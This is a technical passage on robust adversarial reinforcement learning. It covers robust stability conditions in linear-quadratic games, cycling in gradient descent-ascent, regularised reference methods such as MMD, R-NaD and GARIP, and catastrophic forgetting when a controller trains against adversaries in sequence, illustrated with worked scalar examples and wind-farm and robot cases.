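To rule out the runaway adversary, K must satisfy more than ordinary stability. Zhang, Hu and Başar call the extra requirement the robust stability condition. Write P for the total cost per unit of squared initial state when the adversary responds to K as well as it can. In the scalar case K is robustly stable if it is stabilising on its own and the equation

P = Q + R_u K² + (A − BK)² · P R_w / (R_w − C²P)

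has a non-negative solution with R_w > C²P. The smallest such solution is the worst-case cost. The inequality compares two prices. A disturbance w costs the adversary R_w w² now, and the deviation it creates is worth at most C²P w² to the adversary later. If the immediate price is higher, the adversary has a best push of finite size. For K = −6.6 the solution is P ≈ 54.1, and C²P ≈ 1.22 is safely below 2.0736. For K = −4.6 the equation has no real solution, which agrees with the runaway cost in the first table.

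An equivalent form uses the H-infinity norm, a standard measure in robust control. It is the largest factor by which a system can amplify a disturbance, where the size of a signal is the square root of its summed squares. Here the input is the disturbance weighted by its price R_w, and the output is the protagonist's deviation and effort weighted by theirs. K is robustly stable exactly when K is stabilising and this norm is below 1. In the scalar system the norm is

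√(Q + R_u K²) · |C| / ( √R_w · (1 − |A − BK|) ).

| K | H-infinity norm | Adversary's best response |
|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | 1.33 | none |
| −5.4957 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| −6.6 | 0.95 | −2.56 |

By this formula, K stabilises the system without an adversary between about −8.22 and −3.78, but is robustly stable only between about −6.66 and −4.95. An adversary could therefore destabilise the system under well over half of the controllers that are stable without one.

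Keeping the norm small also limits the harm from errors in the simulator. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Cui, Başar and Jiang (2022) use the small-gain theorem, which applies to a loop of the controlled system and an unknown model error. If the norm of the controlled system is below a number γ (here not the discount factor), the loop stays stable for every error whose norm is at most 1/γ. They also warn that a controller trained only to minimise cost in the simulator has no such guarantee. K ≈ −5.20 happened to be robustly stable in the example.

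### One protagonist step per solved adversary problem

The protagonist's trouble at K = −6.6 came from training for too long against one frozen opponent. Zhang, Hu and Başar's remedy is a double loop:

1. Start from a robustly stable K.
2. Hold K fixed and train the adversary until it reaches its best response.
3. Take one gradient step on K, no larger than a set bound.
4. Discard the old attack, and return to step 2.

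They use the natural gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient to account for how often the system visits each state. They prove that every K along the way remains robustly stable, so the adversary always has a best response. They also prove that K converges to its equilibrium value at rate O(1/N), where N is the number of protagonist updates, so halving the error bound takes about twice as many updates. Convergence can be faster close to the equilibrium.

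In the scalar example, the largest step size allowed at the start is about 0.018. The first update moves K from −6.6 to −5.78, and the next two move it to −5.66 and −5.59. The first step goes in the same direction as the one that failed against the frozen adversary. But at K = −5.78, the adversary's best response changes from −2.56 to +0.40. The controller has stopped overcorrecting, so the adversary pushes the state away from the target again, and the controller can't exploit an outdated attack.

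The guarantee lets the adversary train for any length of time but allows the protagonist only a single step. The Arms Race runs on the wind farm gave each side a long turn, so the theorem would not cover them even if a wind farm were linear. Bu and colleagues proved independently that either player can take the slow role if the starting policies are suitable. The slow player, or leader, must use the natural gradient or a faster second-order method, while its opponent can use any of several gradient methods. The second-order method converges quadratically, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step once the error is small. Their proof also drops an assumption from *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (2019), which they describe as requiring Q − R_w L² to be positive at the equilibrium. The scalar example does not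 meet that requirement, because its value of Q − R_w L² is −0.62.

Real learners estimate their gradients from samples and must stop training the adversary at some point. Cui and colleagues extended the double loop to allow for both. They showed that small errors in each update still leave the controller close to the optimum, and that the adversary's training can stop after a number of steps that does not grow as the protagonist improves. *An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (2026) handles unknown dynamics with an algorithm that estimates A, B and C from data and accepts only models for which the game has a stabilising solution. The analysis assumes that the system stays excited enough for the data to reveal its behavior.

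In simulation, Zhang, Hu and Başar also reached the equilibrium with simpler schedules, either alternating single steps or updating both sides simultaneously with the same step size. Most of the successful runs started from a robustly stable K. From other starts, the methods worked only sometimes. Even from a robustly stable start, some runs failed when the adversary took several steps per turn without finishing its training, so a few steps per turn are not always safer than one.

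Nobody has a general proof for the simultaneous version, and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition alone cannot provide one. This condition requires the gradient to be large wherever a player is far from its best score, which is enough for gradient descent to reach the optimum when there is only one learner. *Online Min-Max Optimization* (2026) notes that each side of the linear-quadratic game satisfies the condition, provided that its best response is well defined. But Mourrat (2026), in *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*, constructed a smooth function that satisfies it for both players and on which simultaneous learning can circle the equilibrium forever. Learning converges if it starts close enough, and making one side much faster than the other can help. Mourrat's function is not a linear-quadratic game, so those games may have some further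 property that prevents circling.

### Repairing a bad start

A practical method needs a way to find a K in the robustly stable set. Zhang, Hu and Başar start with any stabilising K and lower its H-infinity norm before introducing the adversary. They change each entry of K slightly in both directions, measure the effect on the norm, and move K in the direction that reduces it. In the scalar system, this brought the norm below 1 from a start of K = −4.6, which only requires moving K about 0.35, to just past −4.95. Alternating single steps between the controller and the adversary then converged quickly to the equilibrium.

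The method needs a way to measure the norm, from a model or from experiments. Zhang, Hu and Başar had no proof that it always succeeds. The norm is not a convex function of K, so a search could in principle stop at a poor local minimum. The norm also has kinks where its gradient is undefined. Two papers from 2026 address this kind of search. *Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Convex Liftings* uses the fact that a change of variables can make such control problems convex. *Algorithmic Optimality Guarantees for Nonsmooth $H_\infty$ Output-Feedback Policy Search* studies convergence rates for controllers that receive only some measurements, not the full state.

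### When each player has its own positive cost

The protagonist could benefit from instability only because the adversary's effort entered its cost with a minus sign. Handwerker, Thömmes and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise*, study games without that minus sign. Each player has a separate cost, which deviations always raise and no player's effort ever lowers. The players update one at a time. Handwerker and colleagues prove that every update keeps the system stable if it starts stable, and they give a method for finding a stable start. Their result applies to random systems, where stability means that the average squared state decays to zero.

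Even so, stable updates may not converge. With three or more players, the order in which they update can determine whether the method is drawn toward a particular equilibrium. Ordinary gradient learning can do worse in such games, where one side's gain is not exactly the other's loss. Mazumdar (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, generated many linear-quadratic games in which learning avoids the equilibrium even when it starts nearby, and observed it settling into cycles. The drone-interception games are not zero-sum either, so the guarantees for zero-sum games would not cover them even if drones had linear dynamics.

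### What carries over to neural controllers

The infinite costs depend on three features that most neural experiments lack: the adversary's push grows in proportion to the state without limit, the task never ends, and the protagonist receives credit for the adversary's effort. In Pinto and colleagues' experiments, the adversary had limited force, the episodes were finite, and the adversary was not penalized for effort. Quick and colleagues also cap the adversary's sensor errors, and they test controllers over 200 control steps. Since a turbine's simulated power cannot be negative, their reward cannot fall below −1 at any step. Neither side can reach an infinite score, and the protagonist earns nothing from the adversary's effort.

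Limiting the adversary does remove the runaway attack in a linear system. If |w| is at most 1 and K = −4.6, the deviation can never exceed 0.15/(1 − 0.63), or about 0.41. But real controllers have limits too. If |u| is also at most 1, even full effort cannot stop the deviation from growing once it passes 0.45/1.7, or about 0.26. An adversary that starts at x = 0 and pushes in one direction can push the deviation past that point in three steps against K = −4.6, and in five against K = −5.4957, the equilibrium policy of the unclipped game. Clipping u therefore makes that equilibrium policy unsafe. A controller with K = −6 remains safe because it cancels the existing deviation exactly at each step, which keeps the deviation within 0.15 and uses at most 0.9 of the available effort.

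Finite episodes give less protection than they appear to. A deviation that grows by 5 per cent per step is about 17,000 times larger after 200 steps, so the cost is finite but hardly useful as a training signal. Discounting can also hide slow instability. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total cost stays finite even if the state grows by nearly 0.5 per cent per step forever.

Experiments with neural networks show a milder version of the runaway adversary, in which the robot keeps falling over. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the states of a simulated two-legged walker as it trained against an unrestricted adversary. Many were close to collapse, with a low torso and almost no forward speed, so the protagonist got little practice at walking. They then made the adversary's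 reward depend on how close the robot was to falling. Over five seeds, weakening the attack in risky states made returns much higher and less variable than ignoring the risk did, while strengthening it there made training unstable. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also adjusts the size of the attack to the state, because an attack of fixed strength tends to be either too destructive or too mild. Some attacks also leave even an optimal policy unable to do the task.

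Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, restrain the adversary by a method closer to the linear-quadratic game. Their objective is the protagonist's accumulated cost divided by the accumulated squared disturbance, so the adversary gains from a larger push only if the cost rises by a greater proportion than the squared disturbance. The protagonist's update leaves out the disturbance term and lowers only the task cost. The protagonist therefore has no incentive to make the adversary spend effort, the incentive that ruined the controller that started at K = −6.6. On a simulated double pendulum, the method had the lowest cost at every tested force, including one beyond the training range, and in eight of nine combinations of altered masses. The advantage was smaller on an easier single pendulum. Lee and Lee borrow the ratio from H-infinity control but state that it carries no formal H-infinity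 guarantee, since it measures performance against one learned adversary, not the worst possible disturbance.

A controller can come to rely on a frozen opponent even when no cost is infinite. Pinto and colleagues foresaw that a protagonist could overfit to an adversary that never changes. If a wind-farm adversary always adds 10 degrees to the reported wind direction, the best response is to subtract 10 degrees, which puts the controller off by 10 degrees when the sensor is accurate. A long turn against that adversary would reinforce the error while the score kept improving.

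## Why do protagonist and adversary chase each other in circles?

If an adversary always adds 10 degrees to the reported wind direction, the controller learns to subtract 10. The adversary can then switch to subtracting 10, which leaves the controller 20 degrees off. Once the controller learns to add 10 instead, the adversary's original attack works again. Each side improves against its current opponent at every turn, yet both end up back where they started. Unlike the breakdowns in linear systems, this cycle can occur even when the machine is stable and the cost is finite.

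### The smallest game that cycles

The two-sensor game behaves in the same way, and a little algebra reduces it to its essentials. Let p be the probability that the controller relies on sensor A, and q the probability that the adversary falsifies A. Averaging over the four cells of the table gives

J = 6 − 12(p − ⅓)(q − ½).

With x = p − ⅓ and y = ½ − q, this becomes J = 6 + 12xy. The 6 and the 12 only change the scale of the scores, so the game to study is

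J = xy,

where the protagonist chooses x to make J large and the adversary chooses y to make it small. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If y is positive, the protagonist gains by raising x. Once x is positive, the adversary gains by pushing y below zero, and then the protagonist has to bring x down again.

Suppose both sides learn by small gradient steps of size η. The slope of J is y in the x direction and x in the y direction, so when both sides update at once, as in concurrent self-play,

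x′ = x + ηy and y′ = y − ηx.

Squaring and adding these gives x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²), because the cross terms cancel. Each update therefore multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the distance is 1.64 times larger after 100 updates. The pair circles the equilibrium about once every 63 updates and ends each lap 37 per cent further out. With η = 0.01, a lap takes about 630 updates and adds only 3 per cent to the distance, but no step size makes the distance shrink. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) cites an earlier proof that a family of standard learning rules drifts away from the equilibrium in this way, even when the step size shrinks over time.

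Taking turns changes the result. If the adversary responds to the protagonist's new policy instead of its old one, the updates are

x′ = x + ηy and y′ = y − ηx′.

Now x² + ηxy + y² stays constant from round to round. For any η below 2, this confines the pair to an ellipse around the equilibrium, so it neither diverges nor converges. With η = 0.1 the ellipse is nearly a circle, and the distance from the equilibrium varies by about 5 per cent over a lap. Bailey and colleagues prove the general version for games in which each policy is a list of numbers and the score is linear in each list. They also show that the policies return arbitrarily close to their starting point infinitely often.

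Arms-race training with long turns replaces these small steps by something close to a full best response. If x and y must lie between −1 and 1, the protagonist's best response is to match the sign of y, and the adversary's is to take the opposite sign to x. Starting from x = y = 1, the two sides jump around the corners of a square:

| Turn | Side that trains | x | y | J afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
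| 1 | Adversary | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | Protagonist | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | Adversary | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | Protagonist | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After four turns, the protagonist and adversary are back where they started. Each side gains as much as it can on each of its turns, so a chart of its progress during those turns would look excellent.

Training a neural network adjusts thousands of weights, which together determine a probability such as p, rather than adjusting x directly. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) studies a two-action game, like the one with two sensors, in which each player's probability is an arbitrary smooth function of that player's weights. In the limit of very small steps, and from suitable starting weights, the probabilities still swing around the equilibrium like an ideal pendulum. Learning can also stop at weights where the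 network's output has zero slope, even though the probabilities there are not an equilibrium. A flat training curve could therefore come from such a point.

### The average settles and the last network does not

In the four-turn cycle, x is 1 half the time and −1 the other half, so its average is 0, the equilibrium. An adversary's best reply to x lowers J to −|x|, so the protagonist's exploitability is |x|. This is 1, its maximum, at every turn of the cycle. A protagonist that drew one of its past policies at random for each episode would have an exploitability of 0.

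Alternating gradient steps have the same property. Each round changes y by −ηx, so after T rounds the sum of all the x values equals (y₀ − y_T)/η. On an orbit of radius 1 with η = 0.1, the magnitude of that sum never exceeds about 20, however long training lasts. After 1,000 rounds the average of x is within about 0.02 of zero, and this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/T. *O(1/T) Time-Average Convergence in a Generalization of Multiagent Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves this rate for a wider class of games, and *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) studies it for policies made of probabilities, which cannot be negative. The argument fails for simultaneous updates with a fixed step size, because y_T grows without limit.

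It was partly luck that the full best responses averaged out correctly. In the original two-sensor game, the same four-turn cycle has the controller relying on A half the time instead of a third of the time, so its average policy stays exploitable however long training lasts. Gradient steps average out correctly because the policies stay on different sides of the equilibrium for different lengths of time. Best responses do so reliably only if each side responds to the average of its opponent's past policies instead of the latest one. Training against an opponent pool approximates this.

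An engineer who installs the last network gets none of this benefit. To use the average, the engineer would have to store many past networks and pick one at random for each run, or train another network to imitate the mixture. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists this extra work as a drawback of methods whose guarantees apply only to averages. Random selection also suits poker better than a wind farm, which may run for months without a natural break between episodes, so an attacker would have time to work out which network was in use and target it.

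Averaging the weights of the stored networks is not a general substitute, because a network's output is not linear in its weights. The average of a network that leans left and one that leans right may do something unrelated to either.

### When no pair of single policies is stable

In J = xy, the protagonist can at least aim for a single good policy, x = 0. Some games have no equilibrium in single, or "pure", policies, so a search for one cannot succeed. The two-sensor game has only a "mixed" equilibrium, which involves choosing randomly among policies.

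Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, illustrate the problem with a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary produces wind from the north or the south. If the adversary always chooses north, the robot learns to cancel the wind by pushing north at every step. When the wind stops, the robot keeps pushing and may fall over, and a south wind would be worse still. If the adversary switches to south, the robot learns to push south instead. To walk safely, the robot needs to learn that a strong, steady wind could come from either side. A single deterministic adversary cannot teach it this, because such an adversary has only one response to each situation.

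Adding noise to the adversary's actions does not help much. Learned controllers usually draw each action from a bell curve whose center and width are set by the network. If the curve is narrow, the robot can cancel the wind as before. If it is wide, the adversary draws a new, independent gust at every step, and the gusts largely cancel out. Over 1,000 steps, their average is typically only about 3 per cent as strong as a single gust. The robot learns that wind does not last, so it is not prepared for a steady wind from one side.

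The usual training setup lacks a random choice that the adversary makes once and keeps for the whole episode. Vinitsky and colleagues define the full problem as each side choosing a probability distribution over policies, and they point out that most work on robust reinforcement learning instead searches for one policy on each side. Their remedy is to train several adversaries and draw one for each episode. In principle, a single adversary network could do the same if it received a random number at the start of the episode and could use it throughout, but standard designs have no such input.

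The linear-quadratic game of the previous section has an equilibrium in single policies, and so does J = xy when y can take any value between −1 and 1. If the adversary must blow at full strength, so that y is either 1 or −1, this pure equilibrium disappears. The protagonist's safe choice is still x = 0, but it could do better against either wind by leaning. Leaning stops helping only when the adversary chooses between the two winds at random with equal probability. Whether a control problem has a pure equilibrium can therefore depend on what the designer allows the adversary to do.

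### Beating every predecessor without getting stronger

Engineers often judge progress by whether the newest policy beats the previous one. This test works in a transitive game, where each agent has a rating and the result of a match depends only on the difference in ratings. A game is non-transitive if A beats B and B beats C, yet A does not beat C, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, give a version with infinitely many strategies, the disc game. An agent is a point in a disc, and when agent v = (v₁, v₂) meets agent w = (w₁, w₂), v scores

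v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

and w scores the negative of that. For two agents on the rim of a disc of radius 1, the score is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from v to w. An agent therefore beats everyone on the half of the rim that lies anticlockwise of it, and loses to everyone on the other half. Suppose training starts with agent 0 and each new agent moves 10 degrees clockwise from the last one:

| Agent | Score against its predecessor | Score against agent 0 |
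|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 27 | 0.17 | −1.00 |
| 36 | 0.17 | 0 |

Each agent beats its predecessor by the same margin. Results against agent 0 also improve up to agent 9, so testing against an old opponent would suggest progress at that stage. But agent 27 loses to agent 0 by the largest possible margin, and agent 36 is identical to agent 0. Overall strength never rises, because every agent's average score against the whole disc is zero. The only agent that no other agent can beat is at the center of the disc, where it ties with all of them, and this kind of training never moves toward it.

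Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of this kind is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and they note that few games are purely one or the other. Training against stronger and stronger opponents helps in the transitive part, because an opponent that is far too weak gives the learner almost no signal, but it leads the learner in circles in the cyclic part. In two strongly non-transitive games about dividing limited resources, self-play's final agent did worse than the results of three methods that keep a set of agents. Much of this weakness came from discarding every agent except the last. When they counted every agent self-play had produced, the gap narrowed in one game, and in the other self-play came out slightly ahead of two of the three methods.

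Their setting is symmetric, meaning any agent can play any other, and they explicitly exclude games between different kinds of player, such as predators and prey. That also rules out games between a controller and a disturbance. Two wind-farm controllers cannot play each other, so "controller A beats controller B" has no direct meaning.

The cycling does not depend on that symmetry, as J = xy already shows, but the two games are closely related. If a protagonist and an adversary form a team (x, y), it can play another team (x′, y′) by matching each team's protagonist against the other's adversary. The first team's score minus the second's is xy′ − x′y, which is the disc game's formula. The symmetric theory can therefore describe a controller and its disturbance if we rate them as a pair. But an engineer installs only the controller, and a team's score can rise even when its controller gets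 worse, if its adversary improves enough.

### A penalty that turns the orbit inward

In the linear-quadratic game, the two sides could close in on the equilibrium by taking turns, partly because each one paid for its own effort. In J = xy neither side pays anything for an extreme policy. Regularisation adds such a price. It penalises each side for moving away from a reference policy, and the protagonist and the adversary then play

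xy − (α/2)(x − r)² + (α/2)(y − s)²,

where (r, s) is the reference and α sets the strength of the penalty. The plus sign is correct for the adversary, because it tries to make the total small.

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, study a method called magnetic mirror descent (MMD), named after the pull of the reference, which they call the magnet. In this game its simultaneous updates are

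x′ = (x + ηy + αηr) / (1 + αη) and y′ = (y − ηx + αηs) / (1 + αη).

If the reference is at the equilibrium, r = s = 0, each update multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by (1 + η²)/(1 + αη)². With η = 0.1 and α = 0.2, that factor is about 0.97, so the orbit spirals inward. After 100 updates the distance is 0.23 times its initial value, compared with 1.64 times without the penalty. The penalty has to be strong enough for the step size. At η = 0.1, the orbit spirals outward again if α falls below about 0.05.

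Setting the reference at the equilibrium requires the designer to know the equilibrium in advance. If the reference is instead r = 1, s = 0, with the same η and α, the updates settle at x ≈ 0.04 and y ≈ −0.19, about 0.2 from the equilibrium. The players stop cycling, but they converge to the solution of a slightly different game. A weaker penalty would bring that solution closer to the equilibrium, but the updates would spiral in more slowly and the limit on step size would be lower.

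These calculations assume small steps. If each side trained all the way to its best response, with the reference back at zero, the protagonist would choose x = y/α and the adversary y = −x/α. At α = 0.2, each response is five times as large as the opponent's policy, so the two sides would soon hit their limits at 1 and −1 and return to the four-turn cycle. To stop cycling, an arms race with long turns would need α above 1, which makes the penalty comparable in size to the game's own payoff. Adding a mild penalty to the wind-farm study's Arms Race might therefore not stop it from cycling.

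### Fixed, reset and averaged references

Current methods differ mainly in which reference they use and how it moves. MMD keeps it fixed, usually at the uniform policy, which gives every action the same probability. Sokota and colleagues prove that the last iterate converges exponentially fast to the equilibrium of the penalised game, and that each update divides a measure of the remaining distance by at least 1 + ηα. With a uniform reference, this equilibrium is a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but still sometimes choose worse ones.

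One way to remove the remaining error is to weaken the penalty gradually. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, Yu and colleagues lowered the penalty's weight linearly from 0.2 or 0.4 to 0.001. Exploitability fell at first, then rose as the penalty became small, and lowering the learning rate as well only delayed the rise. The toy game has the same weakness, since its spiral turns outward when the penalty drops too low for the step size. Other schedules can do better. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that played the board game Stratego at a superhuman level after training with a penalty that decreased along a different curve.

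Another way is to keep the penalty and move the reference. In the toy game with α = 0.2, learning settles at about 0.2 times the reference's distance from the equilibrium. Moving the reference to that point and continuing to learn reduces the distance to about 0.04 times the original, and doing so again reduces it to below 0.01 times. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) developed this idea for games with hidden information. It proved that unregularised learning can keep returning near its starting point forever in these games too, and that adding a suitable term to the reward leads to algorithms that converge to the exact equilibrium. The resulting method, Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), periodically resets the reference to the current policy. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) uses R-NaD instead of MMD partly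 because R-NaD's guarantee covers the last iterate and the original game.

NashPG makes the same kind of reset but trains with PPO. Yu and colleagues prove that an idealised version gets strictly closer to the equilibrium with every reset. The proof assumes that learning finishes before each reset and that the equilibrium gives every strategy some probability. The practical algorithm meets neither condition, so it has no guarantee. R-NaD's guarantee likewise assumes that each round reaches its exact solution. In four small games, NashPG was no more exploitable than MMD, R-NaD or two population methods. In three large games, it clearly beat R-NaD, by 0.10 to 0.16 points per game, but it clearly beat MMD only at Texas hold'em. Part of its lead over R-NaD came from PPO rather than the reference. When the researchers gave R-NaD the PPO update, it closed most of the gap in the larger games but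 got worse in the smallest ones.

A reference can also move continuously, as a running average of past policies. In the toy game with η = 0.1 and α = 0.2, if the reference moves 1 per cent of the way toward the current policy after each update, the pair spirals into the equilibrium without any resets. Its distance from the equilibrium eventually falls by about 1 per cent per update.

Two papers from 2026 test this idea. EMAgnet averages the network's weights and penalises PPO for moving away from the averaged network. The average follows the current network closely, which avoids some of the problems of averaging very different networks. Maidment and colleagues prove nothing about convergence, but they compare the methods carefully, using nine games, 24 seeds and the same tuning budget for every method. On Kuhn poker, EMAgnet's last iterate had an exploitability of 0.013, compared with 0.026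 and 0.022 for two versions of PPO with a uniform reference and a decreasing penalty. On a lopsided version of rock-paper-scissors there was no reliable difference. The gap was largest when players had to walk across a small grid to select each move, so that most sequences of actions were useless. A uniform reference keeps pulling the policy toward those useless actions, whereas a running average stops once the policy has abandoned them. In four of the nine games the averaged network was significantly less exploitable than the last iterate, so it may be better to install.

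Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, averages the policies themselves in small games and the weights in larger ones, and compares all three kinds of reference. The results below are last-iterate exploitabilities after 5,000 steps in games that consist of a single table of payoffs, with each method at its default settings:

| Game | No reference | Fixed (MMD) | Reset (R-NaD) | Running average (GARIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
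| Rock-paper-scissors | 1.999 | 0.0000 | 0.0012 | 0.0003 |
| Random payoffs, 10 × 10 | 2.522 | 0.1207 | 0.0944 | 0.0028 |
| Random payoffs, 12 × 6 | 2.101 | 0.1400 | 0.0617 | 0.0052 |

MMD reaches the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors because its uniform reference happens to be that equilibrium. With random payoffs, the uniform reference is not the equilibrium, and MMD stops short of equilibrium, as the theory predicts. On Kuhn poker, exploitability was 0.54 for MMD, 0.30 for R-NaD and 0.076 for GARIP. These figures are the sum of what both players could gain by deviating, while Maidment and colleagues report the mean, so the two papers' numbers are not directly comparable.

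The table overstates the advantage of the running average. With tuned settings, R-NaD matched GARIP on the payoff tables. GARIP also uses an "optimistic" step, which extrapolates from the last two gradients and damps cycles even without a reference. That step alone reached 0.0634 on the 10 × 10 game. Savcı proves that GARIP converges from nearby starting points but only conjectures that it converges from every starting point. If the pull toward the average is too strong in a large game, the policy and its average can both get stuck at a poor policy, with exploitability around 0.1.

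Savcı argues more modestly that the running average is easier to set up. A reference far out of date pulls the policy back to old mistakes. One that resets every 200 updates is 100 updates old on average but nearly 200 at its oldest, while a running average can stay about 100 updates behind constantly. In a simple grid game, training with the 200-update reset produced an easily beaten policy in 10 of 40 runs, and training with the matching running average produced none. Over the full range of settings, though, the failure rates were 32 per cent with resets and 25 per cent with running averages, too close to show that either method was better.

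Regularisation can also make a policy easier to beat. On Animal Shogi, a small relative of chess, ordinary self-play improved steadily without cycling. A newly trained opponent won 25 per cent of its games against the self-play policy and 43 per cent against GARIP's. A penalty for leaving the reference is worth using only if training would otherwise cycle.

### From card games to controllers

Most of this evidence comes from card games, board games and games defined by a payoff table. These games are convenient to study because they are strictly zero-sum and a computer can often calculate exploitability exactly. Yu and colleagues leave games with continuous actions, such as setting a motor's thrust or a turbine's yaw, to future work.

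A network that plays poker outputs a probability for each legal action, so a single network can represent "bet one time in three", and the last iterate can be the mixed equilibrium itself. A standard controller or adversary for a robot outputs one bell curve, which cannot represent a random choice between a strong north wind and a strong south wind with nothing in between. In Vinitsky and colleagues' example, a penalty might stop the adversary from switching sides, but the adversary would then have to settle on one wind direction, on gusts that cancel out, or on hardly any wind. None of these would prepare the robot for a steady wind from an unknown side.

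## How does training in sequence make a controller lose earlier skills?

When a game cycles, a controller can lose to an old adversary even though its learning works perfectly, because the policy that beats the new adversary is a bad reply to the old one. A neural network can also lose a skill when one set of weights might have handled both adversaries, because training against the new one moves the weights away from values that worked against the old one.

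### How new training overwrites an old skill

PPO learns only from its latest batch of experience, and the current adversary largely determines which situations that batch contains. Each update improves the controller's actions in those situations, but it also changes its behavior in every other situation, because the same weights are used in all of them. Training doesn't correct these changes, because the controller earns no reward in situations it no longer meets.

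A controller with two weights can show the effect. Suppose it receives two readings, x₁ and x₂, and turns a turbine by u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ degrees. The first adversary produces the readings (2, 1), for which the correct turn is 1 degree. The second produces (1, 2), for which the correct turn is −1 degree. The reward is the negative squared error. Both weights start at zero, and the controller trains against the first adversary until it makes no error, then does the same against the second.

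| Stage | Weights | Turn against first adversary (right: 1) | Turn against second adversary (right: −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| After the first adversary | (0.4, 0.2) | 1 | 0.8 |
| After the second adversary | (0.04, −0.52) | −0.44 | −1 |
| A solution for both | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 |

After training against the second adversary, the controller turns the wrong way against the first. Its error is 1.44 degrees, compared with 1 degree before any training. The weights (1, −1) would have handled both adversaries, but gradient steps computed from the second adversary's readings lead to the nearest weights that handle the second, which differ from (1, −1).

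How much the controller forgets depends on how much the readings overlap. Here, each one-degree change that training makes to the response to (1, 2) also changes the response to (2, 1) by 0.8 degrees. If the second adversary produced (1, −2) instead, training would leave the response to (2, 1) unchanged, and the controller would forget nothing.

Repetition would also reduce forgetting. If training kept alternating between the two original adversaries, the error against the first, measured after each turn with the second, would fall from 1.44 to 0.92 and then to 0.59 degrees. In an arms race, an old attack returns only if the current adversary happens to rediscover it.

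*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a simulated car that learned to park. The car trained for 500,000 steps on each of four layouts in turn: perpendicular spaces, spaces at 25 and 50 degrees, and parallel spaces. With PPO, its success in perpendicular spaces fell sharply as soon as training moved to the next layout. With Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an off-policy method, the car kept the skill much longer because SAC stores the most recent million steps and keeps training on them. Success in perpendicular spaces began to fall around step 1.25 million, when new experience had displaced about half of the perpendicular-parking data.

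PPO's limit on the size of each update does little to prevent forgetting. It compares the new policy with the previous one only in situations from the current batch, and many small changes can add up to a large one. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies a similar gap in the training of models that handle images and text. A common penalty keeps the model's behavior on the current task close to what it was, but forgetting depends on how far its behavior drifts on earlier tasks. The paper found catastrophic forgetting across several reinforcement-learning methods. This is compatible with the finding in *RL's Razor* (2025) that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training on language and simulated robot tasks, since it can cause less and still cause a lot.

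### Whose skill, and against whom?

In adversarial training, "forgetting" can mean several things. A protagonist can get worse in clean conditions, as the wind-farm controller did partway through its arms race. It can also lose its defence against an earlier adversary while still working well in clean conditions. Gavin and Bronz describe this as a well-known weakness of training against one frozen opponent at a time. The adversary can also lose skills by drifting away from attacks that used to work. Quick and colleagues believe this happened on the wind farm.

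A cross-evaluation matrix can separate these cases if it includes a test with no adversary. Testing successive protagonists against the same old adversary exposes lost defences, and testing successive adversaries against the same old protagonist exposes lost attacks. A falling score on the diagonal is not enough to tell the cases apart, because both players change from one entry to the next.

When one side stops using a skill, the other can lose the skill that countered it. Once a protagonist has learned to resist an attack, the adversary gets no reward from it and may stop using it. The protagonist then gets no more practice against that attack, and later training can overwrite the defence, leaving the protagonist vulnerable if anyone tries the attack again.

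### Training on everything together

Researchers can test whether a loss was forgetting by training one network of the same size on all the opponents together, in random order and with the same amount of practice against each. If this network does as well against every opponent as a specialist trained on that opponent alone, the sequential loss was forgetting, because neither the game nor the network's size made the loss unavoidable.

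Nolle and colleagues ran this test on the parking tasks. They picked one of the four layouts at random for each episode and trained for two million steps, an average of about 500,000 per layout. Success rates were close to those of agents trained on a single layout, even with PPO. The networks could therefore hold all the skills at once, and the order of training had caused the losses. Parallel parking was difficult for every method even when it was the only task, so poor results on it are not evidence of forgetting.

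The test gives a different result when the adversaries require incompatible behavior. Suppose the second adversary in the two-weight example also produced the readings (2, 1), but the correct turn was still −1 degree. No weights could then produce the correct turn against both adversaries. Joint training would settle on a turn of 0 degrees, with an error of 1 degree against each.

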